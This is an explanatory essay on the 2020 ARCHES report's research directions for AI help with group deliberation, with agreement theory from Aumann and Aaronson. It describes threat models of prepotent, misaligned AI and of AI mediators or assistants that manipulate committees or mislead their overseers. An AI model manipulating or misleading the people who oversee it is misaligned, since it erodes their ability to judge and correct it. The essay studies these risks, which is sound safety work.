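# AI help with group deliberation and disagreement: what the 2020 ARCHES agenda asked for and what was built

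## ARCHES and the case for several people directing one AI system

AI help with group deliberation means using AI systems to help people who have to decide something together. Such a system may collect each person's view and draft a statement the whole group could endorse. It may summarise a live discussion and prompt the quieter members, or predict what a committee would decide if it had more time. The obvious places to use it are citizens' assemblies, public consultations and ordinary meetings, but it could also help with the oversight of powerful AI, where several people, companies or governments may share authority over a single system and disagree about what it should do.

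Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argued that AI help with group deliberation and disagreement could lower the risk of human extinction. Andrew Critch was then a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and David Krueger was at Mila, a machine-learning institute in Montreal. CHAI announced the report on 30 May 2020 (*Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)"*). The report covers 29 technical research directions. For each, it describes a scenario in which the work might help, existing research to build on, and ways the results could do harm.

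Critch and Krueger wrote ARCHES for AI researchers, junior or senior, who already had some interest in existential safety (protection against events that would end the human species) and wanted to start on the technical problems. They did not try to show that extinction from AI is likely. ARCHES explains why each of its 29 research directions might help, but it does not rank them or estimate how much each would help. Critch and Krueger deliberately chose directions from different parts of the field and included many that people would pursue anyway for unrelated reasons. They also kept directions with possible bad side effects, since leaving those out would have produced "a very empty document". They make no guarantees about any of the directions, especially if someone deploys the results carelessly or too early. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview later that year, *Andrew Critch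 on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch described the report as a survey, "a view rather than a plan".

The restriction to extinction was deliberate too. Extinction is fairly concrete, and nearly everybody agrees that it would be bad. One of the main arguments for shared control depends on all the parties wanting to survive.

### Prepotent AI

The danger Critch and Krueger have in mind comes from what they call prepotent AI. A system is prepotent if deploying it would change the world at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and if humanity could not stop the change. They count a change as unstoppable only if people would be unable to reverse it even if everyone alive suddenly agreed to do so. Redirecting the change somewhat does not count as stopping it.

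A system could meet this definition without being superintelligent, meaning much cleverer than the best human minds in practically every field. Critch and Krueger name several capabilities that might be enough. One is the ability to outdo the combined efforts of the world's top scientists and engineers. Another is fast self-replication, just as a virus can destroy a large organism by overwhelming its immune system, without being more intelligent than the organism. They also list social acumen, meaning the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources. This is uncomfortably close to the skill an AI mediator needs, because both involve moving many people towards one position.

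Misaligned prepotent AI is prepotent AI whose deployment would create conditions that humanity cannot survive. Critch and Krueger expect this to be the usual outcome if nobody takes precautions. People need a narrow range of temperature, air pressure, oxygen, water and food, whereas machines can run under the ocean, in space and on Mars. Most large changes to the Earth would therefore make it uninhabitable for humans but tolerable for machines. Critch and Krueger leave open how much coordinated care would prevent this.

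By drawing the line at human survival, ARCHES also avoids having to settle what a well-aligned system would look like. Stakeholders (the people or institutions with a say in what a system does) with different values may never agree on that, but they can still agree that a system humanity would not survive is unacceptable.

### Many people, one system

ARCHES treats the use of AI as delegation, in which people hand a task to a system and remain responsible for having done so. It classifies delegation by the number of human stakeholders and the number of AI systems, in that order. In single/single delegation, one person directs one system, and an institution counts as one person if it is organised well enough to act like one. In single/multi delegation, one stakeholder directs several systems. In multi/single delegation, several stakeholders direct one system, and in multi/multi delegation,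 several stakeholders direct several systems.

ARCHES divides each of these categories again by what the humans need to be able to do. Comprehension is understanding how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is conveying what the system should do. Control is the ability to keep or regain command of the situation when comprehension and instruction fail, for example by shutting the system down.

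The three directions on group deliberation and disagreement, numbered 22 to 24, all belong to multi/single instruction, which concerns how several people can jointly tell one system what to do. Direction 25 covers control by several people, so even a complete solution to the other three would not give a committee a way to shut the system off.

ARCHES argues for working on this problem before anyone has made a powerful system obey even one person, because a single/single arrangement is unlikely to last. Critch and Krueger call this the multiplicity thesis. Once a single stakeholder can effectively direct a powerful system, outsiders will want a share in it. Its creators may also disagree over how to use it, particularly if they never expected to succeed and so never discussed the matter. They also have a commercial reason to sell copies, and rivals have strong reasons to build their own. In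 the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch added that companies can sell a system once it reliably does what one customer wants, so the problems of multiple stakeholders and systems would start to develop as soon as single/single delegation succeeds. Yet four of the five earlier research agendas that ARCHES reviews did not directly address systems with several stakeholders.

A respectable argument against the urgency of tools for joint instruction is that people with well-behaved AI systems might coordinate as they have before, through diplomacy, law and standards, without special technology. Critch and Krueger illustrate this view with the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which states concluded only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. Their counterexample is the stock-market "flash crash" of May 2010, which grew out of interactions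 between competing firms' trading algorithms. They do not claim to know which precedent fits better, but make the value judgement that it is wise to prepare technical solutions before the world needs them. Readers who expect ordinary institutions to cope will see much less safety value in these tools, however well they work.

### Collaborative governance and its three expected benefits

Section 7 of ARCHES connects multi-stakeholder research to extinction risk through four objectives. Objective 7.1, facilitating collaborative governance, is the broadest, and the other three rely on it. Collaboration means that stakeholders exchange reliable information and commitments while they oversee AI technology. The objective is to make this easier where it helps and to avoid it where it would be unsafe or wasteful. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch gave an example of the harm that can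 come from not collaborating. If researchers in China and the United States write separate rules, each set may miss dangers that the other covers, and when systems built under the two sets interact, none of those dangers are under control. He thought design could help, and drew a comparison to Google Docs, where two writers can see each other's cursors and negotiate over a sentence without an editing war.

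Critch and Krueger give three reasons why institutions might want to govern a powerful AI capability together:

- (A) to represent diverse views and objectives fairly;
- (B) to pool the knowledge and reasoning of the separate institutions;
- (C) to give enough weight to aims that everyone shares, such as survival, against aims that matter to only one party.

The existential-safety argument in ARCHES is that a committee drawn from several institutions would be less likely than a single institution to take a catastrophic risk, either by accident (because of B) or on purpose (because of C). Fair representation plays no part in this argument, since a committee can hear every member fairly and still be wrong about whether a system is safe to deploy. Representation may matter indirectly, because a party that feels ignored can leave and build a rival system. But this indirect effect depends on the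 problem of races, discussed below, and would need evidence that a fairly represented party actually stayed.

Benefit B requires that the members know different things, that they share what they know, and that the group's conclusion changes in response. If one company's engineers have seen a worrying test result, the committee benefits only if the other members learn of it and change their beliefs. Agreement alone is poor evidence that this has happened, since a group can agree on a mistake. Better evidence would be that the group's judgements are more accurate than those its members would have made separately.

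Benefit C, which becomes Objective 7.3 (reducing idiosyncratic risk-taking), depends on how the system weights different aims. The harm is that one group endangers the whole public for something only that group wants, such as a political programme. Critch and Krueger give no formula, but a simple example shows how the protection would work. Suppose three institutions share a system, and each puts half its weight on human survival and half on a project of its own that the other two do not care about. If the committee averages these weights, survival still gets one half, but each project gets only one sixth. Suppose also that one project would advance its sponsor's aim by *g* but add a risk of extinction that sets survival back by *p* on the same scale. The sponsor acting alone would go ahead if *g* were larger than *p*, while the committee would go ahead only if *g* were larger than 3*p*.

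This protection has limits, even in the same example. If all three institutions want the same project, the threshold falls back to *p*, and the committee is no more cautious than any one member would have been alone. Under majority rule, two members can also trade votes by backing each other's projects, and both gain once *g* exceeds 2*p*. Critch and Krueger accept the risk from a shared project, since their objective leaves the group free to take "broadly agreeable risks".

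In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch imagines a committee in which one member would risk the world for anti-ageing research and another for space travel. Neither will accept the other's gamble, so their disagreement makes them wait until they can proceed with less risk. A tool that found a plan to please them both might give survival its due weight, or it might just remove the disagreement that made them wait. ARCHES does not resolve this tension, which is relevant to every system that people have since built to help groups agree.

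### What can go wrong with a committee

Critch and Krueger say plainly that involving more parties does not automatically make governance safer, and several of their warnings directly undermine B and C. Groupthink, in which members change their beliefs to match the consensus, destroys the independent knowledge that B depends on. Collaboration between institutions can reduce groupthink by exposing people to outside views, or increase it if members come to see the institutions as one large group. Collusion undermines C because the aims that all the parties share may include gaining power over competitors or the public, which is why antitrust law exists. A committee can also diffuse responsibility. Each member may assume that somebody else is dealing with a danger, especially one that everyone knows about, including threats to survival. Critch stressed this problem in the Future of Life Institute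 interview, where he said that the most likely catastrophes are those for which nobody in particular is responsible. Institutions that depend on one another can also fail together, and entangled operations produce unexpected errors.

ARCHES offers little direct evidence against these dangers. It cites research on team errors in aviation, shipping and nuclear power, and studies of organisations that have run hazardous operations with very few failures, including two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and the American air traffic control system. These cases show that some groups manage danger well, but not that joint oversight by several institutions works better than oversight by one. Critch and Krueger treat the question of when it does as beyond the scope of their report. B and C are best read as hypotheses about committees for later work to test.

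### Races and safety systems

Objective 7.2, avoiding races by sharing control, addresses a different harm. If only the first developer of a powerful system gets to decide how to use it, each competitor has a reason to hurry and to shift effort from safety to capability. Hurrying also weakens security against theft and accidental release. A military or terrorist group that is losing the race might deploy its system in desperation. Critch and Krueger suggest that the pressure would ease if several parties could direct one system, for instance through inputs that represent the beliefs and values of multiple users. Each party would then lose less by coming second. Competition law may restrict rival companies from pooling control, which is one reason this objective depends on progress with 7.1.

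In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch distinguished sharing control from satisfying everybody. His example was the United States, China and Russia negotiating over a global cybersecurity protocol run by AI. The arrangement might leave one of them unhappy, but it succeeds if they keep working together and do not cause disasters through their competition. By that standard, success depends on whether a dissatisfied party keeps taking part, and high satisfaction with a joint text is neither necessary nor sufficient.

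Objective 7.4 concerns existential safety systems, which are organisational units of people, automated tools or both whose main purpose is to protect the public from extinction-scale dangers. Such a unit might watch for the spread of factories that could easily make a destructive technology, forecast hazardous inventions, warn of conflicts between powerful states or companies, or order dangerous automated systems to shut down. It could also misuse its power. States worried about this may insist on a share in running the unit, fail to agree, and end up with no protection. Critch and Krueger hope that collaborative governance would reduce disputes over who controls the system, and that a mixed group of overseers would keep its risk-taking within limits that most people accept.

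In November 2020, Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* scored existing fields for their helpfulness, which ARCHES had declined to do. Critch called the scores entirely subjective. Preference learning, which teaches a system what people want, got 1 out of 10. Computational social choice, which studies algorithms for turning individual views into group decisions, got 7, though he cautioned that most work in the field "has not been done with existential safety in mind". His reason for the high score was partly political. If researchers show that a demand on AI companies is technically feasible, the companies find it harder to dismiss as unrealistic. Research that made such a demand more credible could therefore contribute to safety before anyone used it to oversee a powerful system.

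Researchers have since built much of what Directions 22 to 24 describe, including the AI mediator that Google DeepMind presented in 2024. Helping a group agree may leave its members better informed about a danger, more protective of the interests they share, or more willing to direct one system together instead of racing to build their own. It may also produce a text that everyone likes without changing any of these things. Did the later work serve the objectives ARCHES gave for it, or did it only help groups agree?

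## What the three directions asked researchers to build

Critch and Krueger introduce each direction's task by comparing it with something people already do for one another, such as a chief executive consulting shareholders. They added these comparisons afterwards. The safety argument is in a separate part, the "scenario-driven motivation", which describes the causal path by which the work could lower the risk of extinction. A researcher can carry out the task, for instance by writing software that helps a group agree, in a setting where that path does not exist.

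The motivations can also conflict. Critch and Krueger accept this and hope the result is a hedged portfolio. They write that, at worst, researchers may have to cut some approaches short.

### AI-assisted deliberation is Direction 4

"AI-assisted deliberation" is the title of Direction 4, which Critch and Krueger classify under one human and one AI system. It is separate from the three directions on group decisions, though its name could describe all of them. They define it as the ability of a computer system to help people reflect on information and reach decisions they endorse on reflection. The purpose is to help people understand powerful AI. An overseer whose system is more inventive than she is may miss signs that it is misaligned or prepotent. An assistant could bring her arguments and observations too complex for her to find alone, or even to reason through fully once she has them.

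Critch and Krueger list each direction under the simplest arrangement in which it would be useful and leave its later uses implicit, so Direction 4's placement does not limit it to people working alone. They expect Direction 4 to contribute to Direction 23, on disagreements about facts, because people who weigh evidence better should be easier to help when they disagree about it.

Critch and Krueger had little research to cite in 2020. They point to two studies in which chatbots that delivered cognitive behavioural therapy online reduced some symptoms of distress, compared with reading an e-book or waiting for a therapist. They infer that similar chatbots might help with difficult decisions, though easing distress is a very different task from judging whether a machine is dangerous. They also cite alignment researcher Paul Christiano's proposal for recursively breaking a hard problem into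 smaller ones, which a research group called Ought had begun to test.

The main fear is that an assistant would mislead overseers or distract them from safety, by accident or by design. Critch and Krueger think researchers may first need a working definition of "misleading". They also worry that people who rely on AI more than on each other to think things through will gradually trust each other less. That would especially hurt a committee, whose members have to believe one another's information and promises.

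### Direction 22: predicting what a committee would decide

Direction 22 is to model how a committee deliberates. A system that serves a committee may need to know what each member wants, how much authority each has, and how their opinions would change as they talked. Even if the committee appoints one delegate to instruct the system, the system may have to model the whole committee to interpret her instructions.

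In one scenario, a committee gives a system instructions with many details missing. The system fills them in by inferring what the members would have decided in a much longer meeting, which saves time and makes joint governance easier. In another, a member is thinking of leaving to build a competing system. If the shared system can predict how the committee's discussion of the possible departure would go, it may be able to follow instructions in a way that keeps the member from leaving. In the scenario closest to extinction risk, Critch and Krueger want the system to be as careful as the committee would think reasonable if it examined the system more closely. They suggest that modelling how a committee accepts or rejects risks may be easier than modelling its deliberation in general.

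The longer-meeting scenario has a weakness that ARCHES does not discuss. In real meetings, people share facts that only they know. A model fitted to the committee's past behaviour might predict that an engineer will object to a kind of plan she has opposed before, but it cannot supply the test result she saw yesterday. This hardly matters for routine details, but it matters for a decision to deploy a powerful system, because sharing what each member knows is a main reason for having a committee. Researchers would also have trouble checking the prediction unless they sometimes held the long meeting and compared the results.

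Critch and Krueger suggest building the model in three steps:

1. Choose an existing AI model of several interacting agents and assume that the committee members behave similarly.
2. Fit its parameters to the committee's observed behaviour.
3. Use the fitted model to predict what the committee will do or think.

Models of coordination may be enough for a committee whose members share a goal. If their goals differ, the model has to represent a negotiation, and Critch and Krueger found little existing work on spoken negotiation among more than two parties. They recommend models of two-party bargaining as inspiration. They also concede that a system may sometimes serve a committee well without modelling its deliberation.

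ARCHES warns that Direction 22 could have manipulation as a side effect. A system that can predict which argument will persuade which member could use that to change the committee's judgement, whether or not anyone intended it to. Direction 22 also conflicts with Direction 21, which aims to let a committee discuss a system in private.

### Direction 23: settling disputes about facts

Direction 23 is a service that helps resolve belief disagreements (disputes about what is true or likely) among people who oversee "impactful systems or processes, including AI systems". Critch and Krueger compare it to organising a workshop. Some invitees wrongly believe the venue is hard to reach by car, and the organiser corrects them by advertising a 20-minute taxi ride from the airport. Two others disagree about whether the date clashes with a private conference. The organiser does not know, so she asks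 both to check with the people running the conference. Disputes about AI risk will more often resemble the one about the conference, because the service moderating them will rarely know the truth. It can still work out what evidence would settle the question and get the parties to look for it.

Critch and Krueger hope that such a service would help collaborative governance in general by finding the underlying causes of disagreements among overseers, so that their joint judgement is correct.

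ARCHES gives a more specific scenario for avoiding races. In it, two rival AI teams each believe their own approach is safer and more likely to succeed. A trusted third-party system helps them agree in advance on who would probably win a race. They then combine their efforts, and the likely winner gets slightly more influence over the joint project.

A dispute about facts could block such a merger, as an example that is not from ARCHES shows. Suppose each team thinks it has a 70% chance of winning and values a 70% share of control equally. Their claims add up to 140%, so no division satisfies both if they ignore the dangers of racing. If each team counts those dangers as a loss of *c* on the same scale, it would settle for a share of 0.7 − *c*, and a deal is possible only if *c* is at least 0.2. Once both teams accept that the odds are 60 to 40, even a very small *c* leaves room for a deal.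 A moderator could also make a merger possible by showing the teams that racing is more dangerous than they had thought, if that is true.

But the agreement covers only who would win, and the teams in the scenario also disagreed about safety. The likely winner may be the less careful team, in which case the merger gives that team the larger say. The joint project could still be safer than a race, since neither team would need to hurry and the extra influence is slight. But a service meant to improve safety would also have to address whose approach is safer, which is probably harder to settle in advance than who would win.

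In the last scenario, the service detects that a conflict of interest or another personal bias may be affecting one overseer's assessment of a risk. It encourages that person to reflect on it or suggests that they withdraw from the decision. This addresses idiosyncratic risk-taking quite directly, for example when an overseer's employer stands to profit from an early launch. It also gives the service a lot of power, since the committee loses a warning if the service wrongly flags the only member who is worried.

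As starting points, Critch and Krueger cite theorems on when two rational people who share their beliefs must come to agree, and social-science work by Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and colleagues on organised deliberation. They suggest using tools from Direction 4 to automate some of the deliberation procedures. These procedures are the closest practical precedent, but they were for laypeople, while this direction is for overseers.

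Critch and Krueger warn that a service that puts too much weight on agreement and too little on truth could lead whole institutions into groupthink. Research on how beliefs change could also help people manipulate the beliefs of others, so Critch and Krueger ask researchers to share and apply it carefully.

### Direction 24: plans for people who still disagree

Moderation will not resolve every disagreement, so Direction 24 is about finding plans that stakeholders can carry out together while they still disagree about facts or values. ARCHES compares this to a company whose directors are deadlocked over its priorities. The company may split or shut down unless its chief executive finds a plan that at least partly meets every director's concerns. Critch and Krueger see the same skill, exercised over a longer period, in the standard bylaws that lawyers have written and revised for new companies.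 Directors can accept these bylaws before any dispute arises, partly because they specify how a director can leave.

ARCHES gives one short scenario for all four of its objectives. In it, the stakeholders governing a system have conflicting preferences, or beliefs that further discussion will not reconcile. An AI component helps them find a policy that appeals to everyone, which makes them more likely to keep developing, deploying or operating the system together. The safety benefit therefore depends on continued cooperation. The tool has not reduced the pressure to race if the stakeholders like a plan but then work separately. It may also have made matters worse if they stay together to carry out a dangerous plan.

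Critch and Krueger divide the technical work into three problems. For conflicting preferences, they suggest weighting and combining each person's preferences, following the economist John Harsanyi. The parties would still have to agree on the weights. For conflicting beliefs, the system may have to model what each stakeholder believes. They cite earlier work by Critch and Stuart Russell on which plans are Pareto optimal when beliefs differ. A plan is Pareto optimal if, in the stakeholders' own judgment, no alternative is better for one of them without being worse for another.

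The remaining problem is getting people to be honest about their disagreements. Stakeholders may fear upsetting one another, being punished for unusual preferences, or having their mistaken beliefs exploited. Critch and Krueger want a system that leaves nobody regretting their honesty. They take as their example the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, in which each winner pays for the loss their bid causes the other bidders, so nobody gains by misstating what an item is worth to them. Stakeholders could also confide only in the AI system, which might protect what they say with differential privacy, a family of methods that limit how much a result can reveal about any one person.

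Confidentiality may encourage honesty but keep useful information from the rest of the group. If an engineer tells only the system about a worrying test, the plan may become more cautious, but the other overseers will not know why. They could later remove the precaution without realising what it was for.

Direction 24 has the same potential for manipulation as Direction 23, and Critch and Krueger also warn of a slower danger. If a system can always find a plan that everyone accepts, people no longer have to settle factual disputes to get things done, and their beliefs may become less accurate. A good planning tool could therefore weaken the incentive to use a moderation tool. Committees could reduce this danger by trying to settle the facts first and recording what remains in dispute.

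### Critch's argument for work with several stakeholders

Critch did not score Directions 22 to 24 in his November 2020 post, because he rated only areas in which groups of researchers were already publishing. The nearest areas he rated were computational social choice, which got 7 out of 10 for helpfulness, and fairness in machine learning, which got 6. He listed both under several people and one system. Areas with more stakeholders did not always score higher. He gave 8 both to accountability, which he listed under several people and several systems, and to interpretability (research on making a system's reasoning understandable to people), which he listed under one person and one system. But he thought the most important use of interpretability might also involve several parties, because rival institutions and nations may find it easier to cooperate and make treaties if they can understand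 each other's AI.

About half of Critch's motivation for writing the post was a concern that alignment research would not be enough for existential safety. Alignment researchers usually try to make one system do what one person wants. Critch also thought progress in alignment was generally unhelpful to existential safety, because it would speed up the release of powerful systems and leave less time for international treaties.

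In the post, Critch also said he expected social choice to matter because the economy would move too fast for people to monitor once companies were selling powerful systems that obey their users. People would then need algorithms to hold other algorithms accountable, and somebody would have to decide which principles those algorithms should enforce. He considered computational social choice the most mature part of computer science for thinking about that decision. He called it "a terrible idea" to leave the work to future AI systems, since people would then be less able to check the answers. Similarly, a committee whose members have never considered how to combine their views will find it hard to tell whether an AI mediator has combined them reasonably.

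Critch argued that it is unfair to put all of humanity at risk without letting everyone weigh in. This is a reason to consult the public about AI, but the three ARCHES directions focus on overseers and do not include it.

In a comment on Critch's post, Christiano questioned how much of this needed separate technical research. He argued that if AI systems do what their users want, firms and governments can use them through existing procedures, and systems that represent individuals can take part in markets and democracies. Aligned AI might also help people negotiate or draft agreements. Ordinary alignment work would then produce something like Direction 24 as a by-product. Christiano thought it very important to improve institutions, but doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it.

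Critch replied that making each person more effective does not automatically make society better at surviving, and could hasten its destruction. He also argued that a system has to be transparent, and visibly fair and beneficial, or people will fight over what it is doing. He has a point when several people share a system, because "do what the user wants" is an incomplete instruction if they want different things. But committees already have voting rules and chairs for this, so his argument does not show that they need new technology.

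Daniel Filan, another commenter on Critch's post, objected that many demands for AI governance will be unjust or ineffective, for example when established companies capture their regulator. He still thought existential safety would probably improve if people outside an AI company could make demands on it, because most people value survival and outsiders may be less biased about how dangerous the company's technology is. But he thought the structure of governance mattered more than the number of people taking part.

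### Five tests for later work

Critch and Krueger proposed no rule for judging whether later work fulfils a direction. The following five tests are an interpretation of their scenarios and warnings, not a scoring system of their own:

1. Are the participants people who oversee or control a powerful system?
2. Is their dispute about that system or its risks?
3. Do the researchers measure truth or caution as well as agreement?
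4. Does the result bind anyone or keep the parties cooperating?
5. Did the researchers measure manipulation and groupthink?

The test about participants reflects the fact that all three directions involve people with authority over something powerful. Volunteers can stand in for them in early experiments, but real overseers have expertise, their money and careers are at stake, and some can leave and build a rival system. ARCHES treats public debate separately, listing poor discussion of existential risk from AI as a hazard. False alarms, party politics, secrecy about dangerous information or an association with science fiction could damage that discussion. Critch and Krueger say they have no technical direction to offer against this hazard and suggest social-science research instead. A tool that improved public debate about AI could therefore help with safety without fulfilling Directions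 22 to 24.

The subject of the dispute matters because the scenarios depend on technical judgements under uncertainty, such as who would win a race or how much risk to accept. Direction 23 extends to other impactful systems, so a dispute among the operators of a nuclear plant would also be informative, more so than a dispute about a local tax.

Researchers can measure whether a group reaches true conclusions by asking it questions with known answers, or by asking for forecasts that they can check later. Caution is harder to measure, because they would have to offer the group a risky option and see whether it accepts less often than its members would have alone. The level of agreement in a group doesn't show whether the group is right or cautious.

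The test of whether results are binding follows from the role of commitments in collaborative governance. A contract or a vote with legal force would meet it, as would evidence that a dissatisfied party kept taking part.

Participants' satisfaction is poor evidence that a system has not manipulated them, because people who have been manipulated may also be satisfied. A better check, based on Direction 4's standard of reflective endorsement, would be to tell participants how the system influenced them and ask whether they still accept the result. To detect groupthink, researchers could record each member's private opinion before and after the discussion and see whether well-founded minority views disappear.

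Work that fails some of these tests can still be useful. Critch and Krueger distinguish the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment, and an experiment on volunteers may produce methods that others later adapt for overseers. A working tool could also make a demand for joint oversight more credible, as Critch hoped. But people may then trust the tool in situations very different from the ones researchers tested it in. Critch and Krueger warn that safety techniques that work for present-day AI but fail for more powerful systems could create a false sense of security.

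## Theory of settling beliefs and of planning without agreement

A group that followed Directions 23 and 24 would settle the factual disputes it could and then plan around the rest. Economists and computer scientists had studied both steps long before ARCHES. They had proved that honest people who start from the same assumptions must end up agreeing, and had begun to describe good plans for people who never agree. These proofs rely on conditions, most of which a committee overseeing powerful AI would not meet.

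### Why honest people should agree

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. A prior is the probability someone gives an event before seeing any evidence, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two have seen different evidence and neither reveals it.

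To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Alice gives a claim probability *q* and Bob gives it probability *r*. Take the smallest set of situations that they commonly know to contain the truth. This set divides into separate pieces, one for each thing Alice might have learned, and her probability is *q* in every piece, since otherwise *q* would not be common knowledge. The claim's probability over the whole set is therefore also *q*. Dividing the same set by what Bob might have learned gives *r*. Alice and Bob share a prior, so the claim has only one probability over that set, and *q* = *r*.

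Two people can know each other's probabilities for a claim and still disagree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely situations, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and a claim that is true in *a* and *d*. Alice can tell only whether the situation is in the pair *a* and *b* or the pair *c* and *d*. Bob can tell only whether it is *d*. If the truth is *a*, Alice thinks the claim is 50% likely and Bob thinks it is 33% likely. Each can work out the other's probability, but Bob cannot rule out *c*, where Alice would not know whether his probability was 33% or 100%.

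They can end the disagreement by talking. When Bob says "33%", both know that the situation is not *d*. In *c*, Alice would now drop to 0%, so when she answers "50%", Bob learns that the situation is *a* or *b* and moves to 50% as well. Bob already knew that Alice's number was 50%, but he learned something new when she kept it after his announcement.

A moderator should aim to pool people's evidence rather than average their opinions, as a simpler case shows. Alice and Bob oversee an AI system and start with even odds that it has a dangerous ability. Alice's test gave a result that is four times as likely if the ability exists, which takes her to 80%. Bob's independent test gave a result that is twice as likely if the ability doesn't exist, which takes him to 33%. Pooling the evidence means multiplying the odds, and 4/1 × 1/2 gives 2 to 1, or 67%. Averaging their opinions gives 57%. If their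 committee's rule is to pause the launch whenever the ability is at least 60% likely to exist, the committee would pause based on the pooled estimate but go ahead based on the average.

When two people pool their evidence, the resulting probability can fall outside the range of their separate opinions. If two overseers each reach 80% through independent tests, the combined odds are 16 to 1, or 94%, and both should become more worried. If they reached 80% by reading the same test report, the combined probability is still 80%. A mediator that sees only their opinions cannot tell these cases apart.

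Aumann makes a related point with a coin of unknown bias. Someone who sees one head in a single toss should expect heads next time with probability 2/3, and so should someone who sees three heads in four tosses. A listener who hears only "2/3" does not know how much evidence lies behind it. If the two people keep announcing their probabilities, they will eventually agree, but a moderator could save time by asking how many tosses each saw.

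### How much talking agreement takes

Economists had shown that such announcements end in agreement after finitely many rounds, but the number of rounds could still be impractically large. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson (2005) first conjectured that the length of these conversations was a basic reason why honest, rational people disagree, but he ended up proving nearly the opposite.

In his result, two people with a common prior estimate a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the probability of an accident, and take turns announcing their current estimates. After at most 1/(*δε*²) messages, their estimates are within *ε* of each other with probability at least 1 − *δ*. That probability is calculated from the shared prior, so it is the chance of success the two would give themselves before they start. The limit on messages does not depend on how much each person knows.

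| Largest remaining gap (*ε*) | Chance of agreement (1 − *δ*) | Messages needed, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percentage points | 75% | 64 |
| 10 percentage points | 90% | 1,000 |
| 1 percentage point | 99% | 1,000,000 |

The limit exists because people who still disagree have something to learn from each other. Aaronson tracks the average square of their estimates, which grows as the estimates take in more information. Each message raises this average by more than *δε*² until they agree, and the average cannot exceed 1.

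The messages can also be very short. Aaronson imagines an onlooker, Charlie, who shares the prior and hears the conversation but has no evidence of his own. On each turn, a speaker says only whether their estimate is well above Charlie's, well below it or close to it. The number of messages needed still grows in proportion to 1/(*δε*²), though the proof allows for about 3,000 times as many. A neutral moderator could play Charlie's part. The result also extends to larger groups, where the limit grows in proportion to the number of people and depends on how messages travel between them.

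Working out each message is harder. A perfectly rational speaker would need a probability for every possible state of the world, and 10,000 yes-or-no facts give 2 to the power of 10,000 states. Aaronson shows that people with limited computing power could imitate a conversation between perfectly rational speakers, but the time they need grows exponentially in 1/*ε*⁶, and he concedes that the procedure is impractical.

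### Agreeing without being right

Nothing so far guarantees that the two people agree on the truth. Suppose a system fails if exactly one of two settings is on. One engineer has checked the first setting, another has checked the second, and each setting is equally likely to be on or off. Both engineers put the chance of failure at 50%, so they stop once they have shared their estimates. If they had told each other what they saw, they would have known whether the system would fail. Psychologists study a similar problem in hidden-profile experiments, in which a group has to combine facts that its members hold separately.

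Agreement does bring accuracy under a condition that *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls "rectangle substitutes". Roughly, each person's information must be worth less to someone who already has the other's. The engineers' information doesn't meet this condition, because knowing one setting is useless without the other. When the condition holds, two people who continue Aaronson's short-message conversation until they agree very closely also end up close to the estimate they would have made by pooling their information. To be accurate within *ε*, they need a number of bits proportional to 1/*ε*³. They also stay in fairly close agreement afterwards, whereas Aaronson warns that in general two people can nearly agree for a long time and then disagree sharply after one more message. Overseers can't count on the condition, because accidents often come from combinations of faults that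 looked harmless separately.

Committees often discuss what to do rather than how likely something is. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (August 2026) analyzes a version in which people exchange views about the best action until they agree, and somebody else then acts. Reaching agreement can take arbitrarily many bits even when a short exchange would be enough for a good decision. The share of the achievable reward that agreement secures can also shrink exponentially as the problem needs more communication. A mediator that keeps a committee talking until everyone names the same action could therefore waste the members' time and still leave them with a poor choice.

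### Overseers who start from different assumptions

The common prior is the most disputed of these assumptions. John Harsanyi had argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann pointed out that people respect one another's opinions and still disagree strongly, which might count against Harsanyi. But he thought they might also disagree because they suspect each other of systematic biases, such as ignoring unpleasant information.

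*Almost common priors* (Hellman 2013) shows how far two people can disagree when their priors are close but not identical. For each person, Hellman takes all the priors that could have produced their present beliefs, then finds the closest pair with one prior from each set. Let *d* be the largest difference between these two priors on any event. If the two people's probabilities for a claim are common knowledge, those probabilities differ by at most *d*. The theorem does not depend on the priors the two people actually started with. In one of Hellman's examples, they start with clearly different priors, but their later beliefs could equally have come from a single shared prior.

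Hellman also proved that *d* never grows as people receive more information, and that it reaches zero after a limited number of steps. The limit can be very large because it grows with the number of possible situations, and 30 yes-or-no facts produce over a billion of those.

Overseers who agree closely overall can still disagree sharply when there are signs of a rare disaster. Suppose two overseers differ only on what one warning sign would mean, and both give the sign one chance in a thousand of appearing. Alice would treat it as near-proof of danger, and Bob would treat it as a sensor fault. Until it appears, their estimates of the danger differ by at most a tenth of a percentage point. If they both see it, they disagree almost completely. *d* has not grown, because it covers all the possible situations together and most of them do not include the sign. People can therefore work together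 for years without finding out that they would disagree in an emergency. A moderator could look for such disagreements in advance by asking each overseer what they would conclude from various warnings.

Overseers of powerful AI also violate the other assumptions. Aumann's two people trust each other's reports, but rival companies have reasons to play down their own risks and exaggerate a competitor's. Trade secrets and security rules stop them from explaining their estimates. Ordinary arguments are also far from the theory. In Aaronson's example, Bob thinks something is 5% likely and Alice tells him she thinks it is 90% likely. Under the theory, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average, but hardly anyone enters an argument expecting that.

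Aaronson also argues that several of the usual excuses for disagreement, such as ambiguous wording or different ways of weighing evidence, don't apply to people who share a prior, because the prior would cover those too. So the theory doesn't predict that real overseers will agree, but it does give a moderator a reason to find out whether a dispute comes from unshared evidence, which talking can fix, or from different starting assumptions, which may persist however long people talk.

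### Agreement theory in AI alignment

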